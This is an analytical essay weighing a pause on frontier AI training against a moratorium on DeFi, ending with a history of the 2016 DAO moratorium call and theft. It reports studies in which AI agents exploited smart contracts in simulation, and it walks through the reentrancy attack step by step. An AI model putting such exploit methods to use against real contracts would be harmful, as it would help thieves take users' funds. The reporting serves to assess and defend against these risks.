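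Other proposals would require a much longer pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a halt, want to use the pause to make some humans more intelligent and let them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the enhancements, wait until the enhanced people are ready to work, and then wait for their results. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt until scientists have justified confidence that it is safe to resume, which they say could require decades of research.

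A complete halt could also stop the safety research it was meant to allow time for. Pachocki notes that past advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was key to training early AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. He also considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because people will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he rejects this as an excuse for recklessness. Defenders could still use finished models during a pause on training, which would help them as long as attackers were not getting better ones.

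Carlsmith proposes restraint in stages, with developers having to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability and research continuing in between. Amodei's second essay on pacing included a modest version of this, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help build a better one. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also make the company release the model to the public during the wait, which he thinks would help people improve alignment from one model to the next. However, a public release would also give access to people who might misuse the model.

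### Is it too early?

If the final months before self-improvement are the most valuable, pausing now could waste them. Researchers would study weaker models, and the public might be less willing to accept a second pause if the first seemed unnecessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

*AI pause*, an essay in favour of stopping soon, offers two replies. The first is that nobody can stop the whole industry at the exact moment it becomes necessary, so the process has to start earlier. The second is that a successful pause would make another more likely, because people would have seen that it was possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, adds a third reply in *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how future events could make AI harder for governments to restrain even if they wanted to.

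The replies give good reasons to start early on building the means to pause. They don't show that training should stop early, since a government could set up inspections and legal powers while companies kept training.

### Stored-up progress and less cautious rivals

Pausing training would not automatically stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. Patel warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global halt. When the halt ended, developers could use all the accumulated infrastructure and ideas at once and skip the intermediate models that might have exposed a problem.

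Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. As a rough calculation, if that continued through a two-year pause, there would be three halvings, and each chip could do the work of eight. If the number of chips also doubled, the first training run after the pause could have 16 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Algorithmic progress would probably slow, though, because researchers need compute for experiments. A government could also limit new data centres, as Sanders's March bill would, or gradually raise the permitted size of training runs. Stored-up progress is therefore a strong objection to a pause that ends all at once, but a much weaker one to a pause lifted in stages.

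The same arithmetic applies to anyone who ignores the pause. By Carlsmith's calculation, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute could catch up with a stationary leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The underlying estimate is uncertain, and across its full range of 5 to 14 months per halving, the developer with 10% would need between 17 months and nearly four years. Automated research could shorten these times.

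Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's version of this objection is that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In *Open Thread 427*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that debates about pausing rarely get past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Most current proposals ask several countries to stop together. But doubt that China would keep an agreement is a reasonable objection even to a joint pause.

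Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that, if democracies lost their lead, an authoritarian government might use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance, which could be as hard to reverse as a loss of control to AI. Carlsmith still guesses that a large coalition could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a world-ending system. Pauses lasting decades look much less feasible, because algorithms would keep improving and small hidden projects would become more dangerous.

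A stricter pause might hold for longer, but it would bring other dangers. At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. How much surveillance a pause would need depends on what it bans. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors can look for them without reading everyone's messages. Ruling out secret work on algorithms would take much more intrusive monitoring, which Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". Carlsmith worries most that an international pause could concentrate power over AI in a single project or country.

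### How many lives would a delay cost?

If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and greatly extend people's lives, some people would die waiting for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a model in 2026 to work out how long people alive today should want to wait. According to Carlsmith's summary, the best delay is usually short, and at most a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This is true even if the initial risk of dying from superintelligence is 99%. The best delay depends most on how quickly that risk falls.

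A simplified version shows why. Suppose that superintelligence launched today would kill 20% of people, and that 0.75% of people die each year from other causes. Out of every 1,000 people, 7.5 would die during a one-year delay. But 1.5 of those would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay deprives the other six of the chance of a much longer life. The delay is worthwhile only if a year's safety research saves more than six people per 1,000, which requires cutting the launch risk by more than 0.6 percentage points.

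Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% comes from roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming that people have an average of 40 years left. That would raise the hurdle in the example from 0.6 to 2 percentage points a year. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short pause because it reflects how many people actually die in a year. Over several decades, though, today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

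Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations, who would lose little from a short delay but would never exist if humanity died out. For them, the main downside of waiting is that a different catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, might happen first. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year, so a pause would benefit them if each year of it cut the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. Whether or not future generations are counted, Carlsmith thinks at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if everyone complied and the pause had no other side effects.

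The same reasoning counts against some of the campaigners' demands. Once researchers had made the easier safety improvements, another year of pausing might do more harm than good, especially if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build in the meantime. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk was falling, or who would wait for a formal proof of safety. The Statement on Superintelligence's requirement of broad scientific consensus could also make a pause last too long.

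### Would a pause ever end?

Opponents also fear that governments would keep extending a temporary pause until it effectively became a ban. Restrictions on human cloning and on inherited changes to human genes have lasted for years with no obvious end. A pause with vague conditions for ending it, or none, would be particularly easy to extend.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that a pause would become permanent baffling. She compares it to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as beneficial as its supporters believe, future societies are unlikely to forget about it. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that the world could enforce such a decision.

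This objection is also hard to combine with the one about rivals. A pause that fails to stop other developers from catching up is unlikely to keep superintelligence from the world forever. But it could become permanent in countries that obey the law and have no effect elsewhere, which would be worse than either outcome. An expiry date that lawmakers had to vote to extend would make a permanent pause less likely, though it would also encourage companies to wait for the pause to end.

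### A break-even calculation

A simple formula brings several of these considerations together. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risks.

Net benefit = *q* × Δ*p* × *V* − *T* × *C* − (1 − *q*) × Δ*r* × *V*

Here *q* is the chance that the pause holds, Δ*p* is the risk it removes if it holds, and Δ*r* is the risk it adds if it doesn't hold and less careful developers gain ground. *V* is the value at stake, *T* is the length of the pause in years, and *C* is the value lost for each year of delay.

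If *V* is 100, one unit is 1% of everything at stake. In a hypothetical two-year pause that loses 0.3 units a year, success removes two percentage points of risk (Δ*p* = 0.02), while a leaky pause adds one point (Δ*r* = 0.01). The net benefit is then 2*q* − 0.6 − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1.6. The pause breaks even when *q* is about 0.53, so it needs slightly better than even odds of holding. At 70% it gains 0.5 units, and at 40% it loses 0.4.

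| Change to the example | Chance of holding needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A successful pause removes 5 points of risk | 27% |
| A successful pause removes 1 point | 80% |
| A successful pause removes half a point | Cannot break even |
| A leak adds no risk | 30% |
| A leak adds 3 points | 72% |
| Each year costs 0.1 | 40% |
| Each year costs 0.75 | 83% |
| The pause lasts five years and still removes 2 points | 83% |
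| The pause lasts five years and removes 5 points | 42% |

The yearly losses of 0.1 and 0.75 match Carlsmith's figures for other catastrophes and for individual deaths. To justify the two points in the example, someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% would need to believe that a pause could remove about a fifth of the danger. For someone who accepts Christiano's 50%, removing a tenth of the danger would lower it by five points. People can therefore agree on every practical detail of a pause and still disagree about whether to have one, because they estimate the danger differently.

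The formula assumes that a pause either holds or leaks, although a real one could hold for two years and then fail. It also assumes that the inputs are independent, but a longer pause might remove more risk and would be less likely to hold, and the first year of research would probably achieve more than the fifth. The formula has no separate term for surveillance, concentrated power or a jump in progress after the pause, and none for the benefits of more time to prepare for job losses or biological weapons.

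It also assumes that governments must make a single decision today, though they could prepare now and decide later. Carlsmith's firmest recommendation is to build the capacity to pause, because better means of enforcement would raise *q* before any delay began.

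## What is the case for pausing DeFi?

Critics of DeFi have two reasons for wanting to restrain it. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, thinks DeFi could help cause a financial crisis if it keeps growing. Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded the smart-contract security firm OpenZeppelin, thinks AI has made DeFi too easy to rob. Allen wants permanent limits and Aráoz has told friends and family to take their money out, but neither has proposed a moratorium.

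### Shadow banking and 2008

Shadow banking is financial activity that does the work of a bank but escapes bank regulation. It contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and Allen (2023) argues in *DeFi: Shadow Banking 2.0?* that DeFi has the same weaknesses, some in a worse form. The article describes DeFi as of June 2022, but the basic loans still work the same way.

One weakness is leverage, the use of borrowed money to buy assets, which multiplies both gains and losses. Regulators limit it by making banks and brokers require something like a down payment. But before 2008, firms such as the insurer AIG could sell credit default swaps, which pay out if a bond defaults, while setting aside little or no money. DeFi has no legal limit on leverage either. Anyone who can program can create a token, a protocol can accept it as collateral for a loan, and the borrower can use the loan to buy more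 collateral and borrow again.

Suppose ether costs $2,000 and a protocol lends up to 70% of the value of the collateral. A trader deposits 30 ether, worth $60,000, borrows USDC against it, buys more ether, deposits that and repeats. After enough rounds the trader has almost 100 ether in the contract, worth $200,000, and owes $140,000. If ether then falls 13% to $1,740, the trader's stake shrinks from $60,000 to $34,000, a loss of 43%.

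The debt is now just over the contract's limit of 80% of the collateral's value. A keeper repays $70,000 of it, takes 42.2 ether worth $73,500 and sells the ether on a decentralised exchange. If the exchange's pool holds 1,000 ether and 1.74 million USDC, the sale brings in about $70,500 and lowers the pool's ether price to $1,602. Another borrower, with 100 ether and a debt of $130,000, was safe at $1,740 because the debt was 75% of the collateral's value. At $1,602 it is 81%, so keepers can liquidate that loan too.

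One sale would rarely do this much damage, because traders would buy the cheap ether and sell it elsewhere, and an oracle can combine prices from several exchanges. A chain reaction usually needs many forced sales at once. Allen cites a September 2021 episode, recorded by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in which forced liquidations on DeFi platforms accompanied sharp price falls.

A smart contract can't decide to give borrowers another week, as a bank could if it saw a chain reaction coming. Allen calls this rigidity. Whoever controls the contract might be able to suspend liquidations, but the sales would probably be over before officials found that person or scattered token holders organised a vote. Reversing the sales would need agreement among the computers that run the blockchain, which took more than a month after the 2016 hack of The DAO, an investment fund built from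 smart contracts. Developers could write in an exception for emergencies, but the extra checks would add to transaction fees, and Allen doubts that users would pay indefinitely for protection against something that might never happen.

Stablecoins add the risk of a run. Suppose an issuer has sold 100 million one-dollar tokens, backed by $20 million in cash and $80 million in bonds that would fetch only 90 cents on the dollar if sold quickly. If everyone wants their money back at once, the reserve raises $92 million, and the holders of the last eight million tokens get nothing. Anyone who suspects that others are about to redeem their tokens therefore has a good reason to redeem first. Small holders may be at the back of the queue, because many of them cannot redeem tokens from the issuer and have to sell on an exchange. The forced bond sales also lower the price of similar bonds held by others,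 so a run could spread beyond crypto.

BIS researchers had described DeFi as largely self-contained, and they later found that the crypto collapse of 2022 had little effect on the wider financial system. Allen accepts this but sees it as a reason to act before banks become involved. The largest victim of crypto theft in November 2026 was a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which lost about $133 million, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). This was a theft rather than a run, and DeFi is still tiny compared with the banking system, but regulators can no longer take for granted the separation that protected the economy in 2022.

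### What Allen asks for

Allen's priority is to keep banks out of crypto. The 2023 proposals would bar regulated banks from issuing stablecoins, offering DeFi applications, investing in crypto, accepting it as collateral or holding a stablecoin's reserves on deposit. Allen thought US bank regulators already had the power to impose these rules.

Congress could also require a licence for every stablecoin and DeFi application. An applicant would have to show that:

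- the product had a purpose connected to growth in the real economy;
- the applicant could manage its financial and technical risks; and
- it was unlikely to harm financial stability or monetary policy.

Allen expected most existing products to struggle to pass these tests. Exchanges and wallet firms would have to refuse service to unlicensed products, so the public would find them hard to reach. She conceded that there was "no single silver bullet" for stopping DeFi's growth, because some exchanges are decentralised.

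Two years later, Allen (2025) went further in *Minority Day Hearing on American Innovation and the Future of Digital Assets*, telling members of Congress that the most effective protection would be a ban on issuing and trading crypto assets. If Congress wouldn't go that far, it could pass a "Glass-Steagall 2.0", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from securities dealing. It could also classify all crypto assets as securities, or regulate crypto as gambling.

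Allen thinks a ban could be effective even if some people evaded it, since the authorities could act against exchanges and the people with the most votes in a protocol. She cites research that found that 11 delegates at Uniswap, a decentralised exchange, together had enough votes to pass any change.

Allen gives no sign of wanting a temporary ban. In her view, DeFi is mostly an attempt to offer existing financial services without middlemen, but it cannot really remove them, so waiting for the technology to mature would achieve little. The licence is closer to a moratorium because it would stop each product until its developer met a set of conditions.

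### The industry's reply

*Written Testimony of Amanda Tuminelli* (2024), given to Congress on behalf of the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, gives a much more favourable account of DeFi. Tuminelli argues that anyone can inspect a protocol's code and transactions, and that users don't have to trust a broker because they keep control of their own assets. She also argues that DeFi usually costs less than conventional finance and is open to anyone with an internet connection, including people with frozen bank accounts or a collapsing currency.

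DeFi's transparency is an improvement on 2008, when much of the leverage was hidden in derivatives. In the example above, anyone could have looked up the two loans and worked out which would fail at $1,602. But few investors can read the code, and a list of wallet addresses doesn't show which ones belong to the same person. Foreseeing a chain reaction also doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

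The claim about middlemen is weaker, because DeFi users still depend on stablecoin issuers, oracles, wallet developers and large holders of voting tokens. Tuminelli herself notes that centralised exchanges are often the only way to convert ordinary money into crypto and back.

Collateral is probably the best defence of DeFi lending. Most loans have more collateral than debt, and in the example neither borrower's lenders lost anything. Allen replies that requiring this extra collateral is only market practice, which can change, and that the price of a volatile token can fall faster than keepers can sell it. Flash loans require no collateral, because the borrower has to repay within the same block of transactions. An attacker used flash loans to borrow enough voting tokens to push a fake proposal through Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, and took almost $80 million in ether.

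The disagreement over access is harder to settle. Tuminelli's evidence is mostly press reports from places such as Lebanon, Turkey and Venezuela. Allen cites a 2021 World Economic Forum study that found stablecoins offered no compelling advantage for financial inclusion over existing digital services. Both could be right, since a technology can do little for most poor people and still matter a great deal to someone whose bank has failed. A ban would harm that person more than it would harm the average user.

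### The price of finding a flaw

Aráoz's argument is about DeFi's security, not its usefulness. In May 2026 he wrote on X that he considered "all of DeFi unsafe", including Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, which many regard as the safest protocols. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports that he reasoned that AI coding agents had become superhuman at finding vulnerabilities, and that defenders have to fix every flaw while a thief needs only one. OpenZeppelin distanced itself from the warning and pointed out that Aráoz had left the company in 2019.

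Defenders had this disadvantage long before AI, but the cost of expert labour partly protected them. According to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), defenders could often justify more expert work on a contract than an attacker could. AI agents weaken that protection because they can search thousands of contracts cheaply. The agents also benefit from the transparency that Tuminelli praises, because thieves can read published source code as easily as auditors can.

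In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, measured how well agents could do this. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and asked AI models to attack simulated copies. To make sure the models weren't just recalling past attacks, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after March 2025. The models exploited 19 of them, in simulated thefts worth $4.6 million, according to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*.

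The researchers then gave agents 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, and their exploits would have earned $3,694. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the work for $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving an average profit of only $109 per exploit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a thief used it to take about $1,000, according to CryptoRank.

A profit of $109 wouldn't attract many criminals, but costs were falling quickly. Over four generations of Anthropic's models, the number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed to build a working exploit fell by 70.2% in less than six months. If scanning costs fell by the same proportion, each flaw would cost about $518 to find, and the profit would rise to roughly $1,330. An attacker could then afford to search for smaller or rarer flaws.

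Paying more for a model does not guarantee better results. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of agents on real blockchain vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 per case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. Restricting access to the most expensive models would therefore leave thieves with cheaper models that are still effective.

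The same test suggests that defence is harder to automate. The best agent correctly classified 56.4% of the flaws, but the best score for repairing them was 23.4%. Gemini's patches blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches passed the full test, because most also broke the contract for ordinary users. AI companies have released stronger models since June, so the scores are probably out of date, and the gap between finding and fixing flaws may have narrowed.

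AI makes defence cheaper too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists tasks that AI can speed up, including reading unfamiliar code, reproducing a bug and drafting a fix. A developer can scan one contract for about $1.22 before publishing it, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's study had to pay for more than 1,400 scans to find each flaw. Most of the developer's costs come after the scan, because someone has to check every reported flaw by hand, while a thief can simulate an exploit to see whether it makes money. The outcome depends more on how quickly defenders can produce a working fix for a reported flaw than on who finds more flaws.

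### Did thieves use flaws or keys?

Marc Zeller, the founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, which works on Aave's governance, called Aráoz's post "a moronic thing to say". Gizmodo reports him as saying that the code itself caused less than 10% of DeFi's issues in the previous year, while BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Security Expert Warns All DeFi Unsafe as AI Agents Outpace Auditors* (2026) gives the same figure as a share of losses. The difference matters because code flaws cause most incidents but a small part of the losses.

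Two reports from security firms give separate figures for each cause: CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026). The table adds Hacken's earlier figures from BeInCrypto's *Hacken’s Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* (2026) and CertiK's latest from Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Total lost | Lost through code flaws | Another major cause |
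|---|---|---|---|
| January to March (BeInCrypto, from Hacken) | $482.6m in 44 incidents | $86.2m in 28 | Phishing and social engineering: $306m |
| April to June (Hacken) | $763.9m in 67 incidents | $87.7m in 44 | Access control and operations: $674.9m |
| January to June (CertiK) | $1,315.7m in 344 incidents | $151.6m in 204 | Wallet compromise: $444.5m in 33 |
| November (Rivas, from CertiK) | $268.2m | At most $60.6m | Wallet breaches: $207.6m in 11 |

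In the first half of the year, code flaws caused about 60–65% of incidents and 12–14% of losses, depending on which firm's figures you use. Zeller's claim is roughly right about losses but badly wrong about the number of incidents, though he was describing only DeFi in an earlier period. By CertiK's figures, the average loss was about $740,000 from a code flaw and $13.5 million from a wallet compromise.

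Two attacks in April explain much of the difference. Thieves took $285 million from the Drift protocol after compromising people who approved its transactions, and $291 million from KelpDAO, which relied on a single validator for a bridge between blockchains. According to Hacken, a conventional code audit would not have caught either problem.

CertiK (2026) classifies $6.41 billion of October's losses as "exploit", but most of that was presumably the theft from Binance. Pausing DeFi would not have protected Binance's customers, because Binance is a centralised exchange. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, reports that the thieves may have got in through an engineer's laptop.

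None of these counts shows how many thieves used AI. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites figures from the security firm Immunefi showing a record number of incidents for any half-year, even though DeFi exploit losses were 74% below their 2022 peak. There could be more thefts for less money because AI made small flaws worth looking for, or because large protocols became better protected while careless new ones multiplied.

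Aráoz replied that he had never meant only code. He also counts badly chosen settings, poor design and sloppy handling of keys as security failures, and he thinks agents are superhuman at finding those too. The loss figures can't disprove this claim, but tests of agents on contract code are weak evidence for it.

The investor Jacob Franek objected that if Aráoz were right, thieves would already have emptied the largest protocols. The absence of such thefts is good evidence that agents could not easily break everything in May, but it doesn't show that old code is safe. In 2025 a thief took $120 million through a flaw in a contract that had run for years and passed several audits. CertiK found that a growing share of attacks on code hit contracts more than a year old.

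Franek thinks the danger is temporary because, once AI can find nearly every possible exploit, developers will be able to check new contracts before publishing them and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. If so, a moratorium on new contracts could end once the checking tools were good enough, whereas Allen's objections to DeFi have no comparable end point.

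### What would a moratorium achieve?

A moratorium on new contracts would keep some flawed code off the blockchain, but it would not protect the money in existing contracts. It could also stop developers from repairing them. As Tuminelli explains in a footnote, a developer can fix a flaw by publishing a corrected contract and using a proxy contract to redirect users to it. The moratorium would forbid publishing the corrected contract.

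Suppose a protocol holds $100 million, and thieves have a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that lets them take all of it. If the developer needs one month to publish a repair, the expected loss is $2 million. If a six-month moratorium blocks the repair, the chance of a theft rises to 11.4% and the expected loss to $11.4 million. The moratorium would have to prevent more than $9.4 million in losses elsewhere to offset the added loss from this one protocol. Better AI would increase the expected loss from the delay, since a DeFi moratorium would not stop thieves from using newer models.

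Regulators could exempt repairs from a pause, but developers would have an incentive to describe new features as repairs. Someone would have to review each proposed repair, and a public review would show thieves where the flaw was. A secret review would avoid this but would need experts who could work faster than the thieves. Allen's 2025 testimony to Congress strengthens the case for an exemption, although she was arguing against crypto. She warned that software is never finished, because it decays and develops new vulnerabilities as it interacts with other software, and that nobody has a duty to maintain a blockchain.

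A freeze on code would not protect anyone's keys either. In May a thief obtained one of three keys at the stablecoin issuer StablR, where any one key could approve changes. The thief removed the legitimate operators, created about $13.5 million in unbacked tokens and sold them for ether worth nearly $3 million. A moratorium that required every protocol to have an emergency switch could create more such keys for thieves to steal.

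Stopping people from using existing contracts would address Aráoz's worry more directly, if anyone could enforce it, but it could cause the run that Allen fears. Suppose lenders have deposited $100 million in a protocol, borrowers have taken out $80 million, and a government announces that all use must end in 30 days. The first lenders to react withdraw the remaining $20 million, and the others have to wait for borrowers to repay. Many borrowers sell ether to raise the money, its price falls, and keepers liquidate the borrowers who haven't sold yet.

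A surprise stop would prevent the rush by trapping everyone. Borrowers couldn't add collateral, lenders couldn't leave, and people who had turned to DeFi because a bank froze their account would have their money frozen again. Binance's customers were similarly stuck in October, when the exchange suspended withdrawals while crypto prices were plummeting.

A milder order could block only new deposits and loans. Users could still withdraw their money, and the protocol would shrink as borrowers repaid. But lenders would know that no new deposits were coming to replace withdrawals, so the order could still start a rush for the remaining cash.

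Allen's rules for banks avoid most of these problems because they don't restrict the contracts or their users. They would not stop thefts from DeFi protocols, but they would limit how far a collapse could spread. They are also easier to introduce before banks hold much crypto, because banks that already hold a lot would have to sell it, possibly all at the same time.

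## What happened when researchers asked for a DeFi moratorium in 2016?

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its name stands for decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that follows rules in code and has no managers. Slock.it, a small company in Berlin, led work on the code, and the fund opened to investors on 30 April 2016. By late May it was the largest crowdfunding project up to that time, holding 11.5 million ether, then worth about $150 million and roughly 15% of all ether in existence.

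Investors received tokens for their ether and would use them to vote on which businesses to fund. The contract could pay only addresses on a whitelist controlled by curators, a group of well-known people. Their job was to block attempts at theft and leave business decisions to the voters.

On 26 May, two days before the fund closed to new money, *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) asked the curators to stop approving proposals until the contract was upgraded. Dino Mark was a software developer, Vlad Zamfir an Ethereum researcher and one of the curators, and Emin Gün Sirer a computer scientist at Cornell University. Under their proposed moratorium, investors could still trade their tokens or leave the fund, and the contract would keep running.

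### Why it was risky to vote no

Voting on a proposal lasted at least 14 days, and anyone who voted, for or against, could not sell their tokens or leave the fund until it closed. This restriction mattered little to people who liked the proposal and meant to stay, but it gave opponents a reason not to vote.

Suppose an investor has 1,000 ether in the fund and thinks a proposal would waste a tenth of everyone's money. If the investor leaves in time, they keep all 1,000. If they vote no, they keep 1,000 if the proposal fails but only 900 if it passes. Leaving is therefore never worse for the investor's own money, although a no vote might save the fund. Mark and colleagues therefore expected opponents to delay voting no until they were confident of winning, so a bad proposal could look popular for most of the voting period.

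A large investor could exploit this with what the researchers called an ambush. One investor had put in 888,888 ether, which carried 7.7% of the votes. A small proposal needed a 20% turnout and a simple majority, so if opponents cast 10% of all possible votes, just over 10% in favour would pass it. According to *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, a version of the paper on the blog Hacking, Distributed, the large investor would need allies with only a little more than 2.3% of the votes.

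If a large investor and its allies all voted yes at the last minute, nobody would have time to leave the fund. If the proposal paid 100,000 ether to a worthless company that the investor secretly owned, the investor would bear about 7,700 ether of the loss as a member of the fund and have some 92,300 left to share with the allies. The curators would have to approve the company's address first, but a plausible business plan might get past them, since they were not supposed to judge whether a proposal would make money.

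Leaving the fund was also risky. An investor had to request a "split", wait seven days, move the ether into a new "child" fund with the same code, and wait another 27 days. During that time an attacker could buy into the child fund and, with 53% of its tokens, block the investor's withdrawal and demand a ransom.

The researchers proposed a fix for each problem. A grace period between the vote and the payment would let people vote no and still leave if they lost. A direct withdrawal function would make the child funds unnecessary.

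### Who could impose the moratorium?

The curators were the obvious people to start the moratorium because they could do it without changing any code. Adding an address to the whitelist took five of their eleven signatures, so if seven refused to sign, the other four could not approve anything.

Token holders could instead have voted down every proposal, but the rules discouraged voting no. They could also have elected new curators who promised a moratorium. But nobody knew how many token holders were inactive, so that vote might have fallen short of the required turnout.

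Mark and colleagues wanted the existing curators to impose the moratorium first, and the token holders to replace them if they disagreed. This would have made the safer option the default for inactive investors. The request was awkward for a fund that had promised to do without middlemen, because its best protection was a small group of people with a veto.

### The response

The call had good support among investors, according to *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017), a history of the fund. Stephan Tual, Slock.it's chief operating officer, told them that the company would deal with the concerns and there was no need to panic.

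Slock.it's *DAO.Security* (2016), dated the same day as the researchers' paper, offered a full-time security expert for a year for 8,000 ether, then about $96,000, with a free upgrade to version 1.1 of the code. The original plan had included outside audits and rewards for reporting bugs, but investors had thought it unnecessary and too expensive. CoinJournal reported Slock.it's claim that the smaller plan dealt with all the governance problems, including those in the moratorium paper. But token holders would have had to approve the plan under the existing voting rules.

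Supporters of the moratorium also tried a vote. In *Proposal #5*, a page on a wiki about the fund, ChristophM (2016) suggested stopping proposals until token holders had approved a new contract, and moving the money to it gradually.

The fund's business stopped in practice, without a formal decision. Sirer told Cornell's Bill Steele that the warning had led to a "de facto moratorium" on its operations (Steele, 2016, *New cryptocurrency introduces new risks*). None of the business ideas that DuPont followed, including a ride-sharing vehicle and an online gaming system, reached the formal proposal stage. The researchers had more or less got the pause they wanted, but the money was still in the old contract.

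In June other people found a more urgent problem. Peter Vessenes published a warning on 9 June about "race to empty" attacks on Ethereum contracts, according to the references in David Gerard's *The DAO*. DuPont writes that the developers of MakerDAO, a similar but smaller project, tested the attack, found that it worked and alerted The DAO's developers.

Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) quotes Tual's 12 June reply that no DAO funds were at risk. The next day he said that version 1.1 would fix the flaw. Slock.it could not install it until token holders approved the upgrade, after a proposed two-week review. DuPont calls Tual's reassurance technically true, but that is generous because the theft began five days after he gave it.

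### How the theft worked

In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, pays out the money and only then deducts it. A customer who withdrew again before the deduction would be paid twice.

The DAO made this mistake in the function that let investors leave. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the attack through the code. With a starting balance of 100 ether, it would go like this:

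1. The attacker requests a split. The DAO looks up the balance and sends 100 ether to the attacker's child fund.
2. Before reducing the balance, the DAO pays the attacker any reward due from past investments. There is little or nothing to pay, but the payment runs a program at the attacker's address.
3. That program requests the same split again. The balance is still 100 ether, so the DAO sends another 100.
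4. The program repeats the request many times, and the DAO sets the balance to zero only when the repeated calls finish.

Thirty rounds would turn 100 ether into 3,000. The attacker also avoided the last step by transferring the tokens to a second account before the DAO could cancel them, and could then transfer them back and start again.

The thief took about 3.7 million ether on 17 June, roughly 30% of the fund by DuPont's count. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued the loss at more than $60 million.

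### Would the moratorium have prevented it?

A moratorium on proposals would almost certainly not have stopped the theft. A split was technically a proposal, but it asked for no money, and whoever requested it could leave after seven days regardless of the outcome. The curators could not veto this, and the researchers wanted to make leaving easier. The best evidence is that the fund's business had already stopped when the thief struck. Steele's article about the "de facto moratorium" has the same date as the theft.

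On the day of the theft, Hacking, Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) described it as the nightmare the researchers had feared when they called for a moratorium. In 2026, Sirer recalled their message as "do not use The DAO" and wrote that the thief had exploited some of the vulnerabilities they warned about. But the 2016 paper that called for the moratorium lists seven concerns, all about how investors might vote, trade or trap one another. None of them is about the repeated withdrawals the thief used. Sirer's colleague Andrew Miller had warned about that kind of flaw in 2014, but his warning was not part of the case for the moratorium.

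The moratorium could have helped indirectly if developers had used the time to replace the contract. If investors had been able to withdraw directly, many might have left after the warning of 9 June. But the same attack would still have worked on version 1.1, which Slock.it was preparing, because it corrected the order of steps in the function that paid rewards but left the balance update at the end of the split function. The flaw depended on both functions, so reviewers who checked each one separately could easily miss it.

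A broader pause might have done more. If the researchers had persuaded people to stop buying tokens in early May, there would have been less to steal, but the fund was already almost full by the time their paper came out. Blocking splits would have stopped the thief, but it would also have trapped every honest investor's money, and nobody had a key that could do it. The curators could act quickly, but they controlled only a part of the contract that the thief didn't need to use.

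### The decision to rewrite the record

The slow exit that the researchers had criticised now delayed the thief, because the stolen ether had to stay in a child fund for 27 days. On the day of the theft, Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether immediately.

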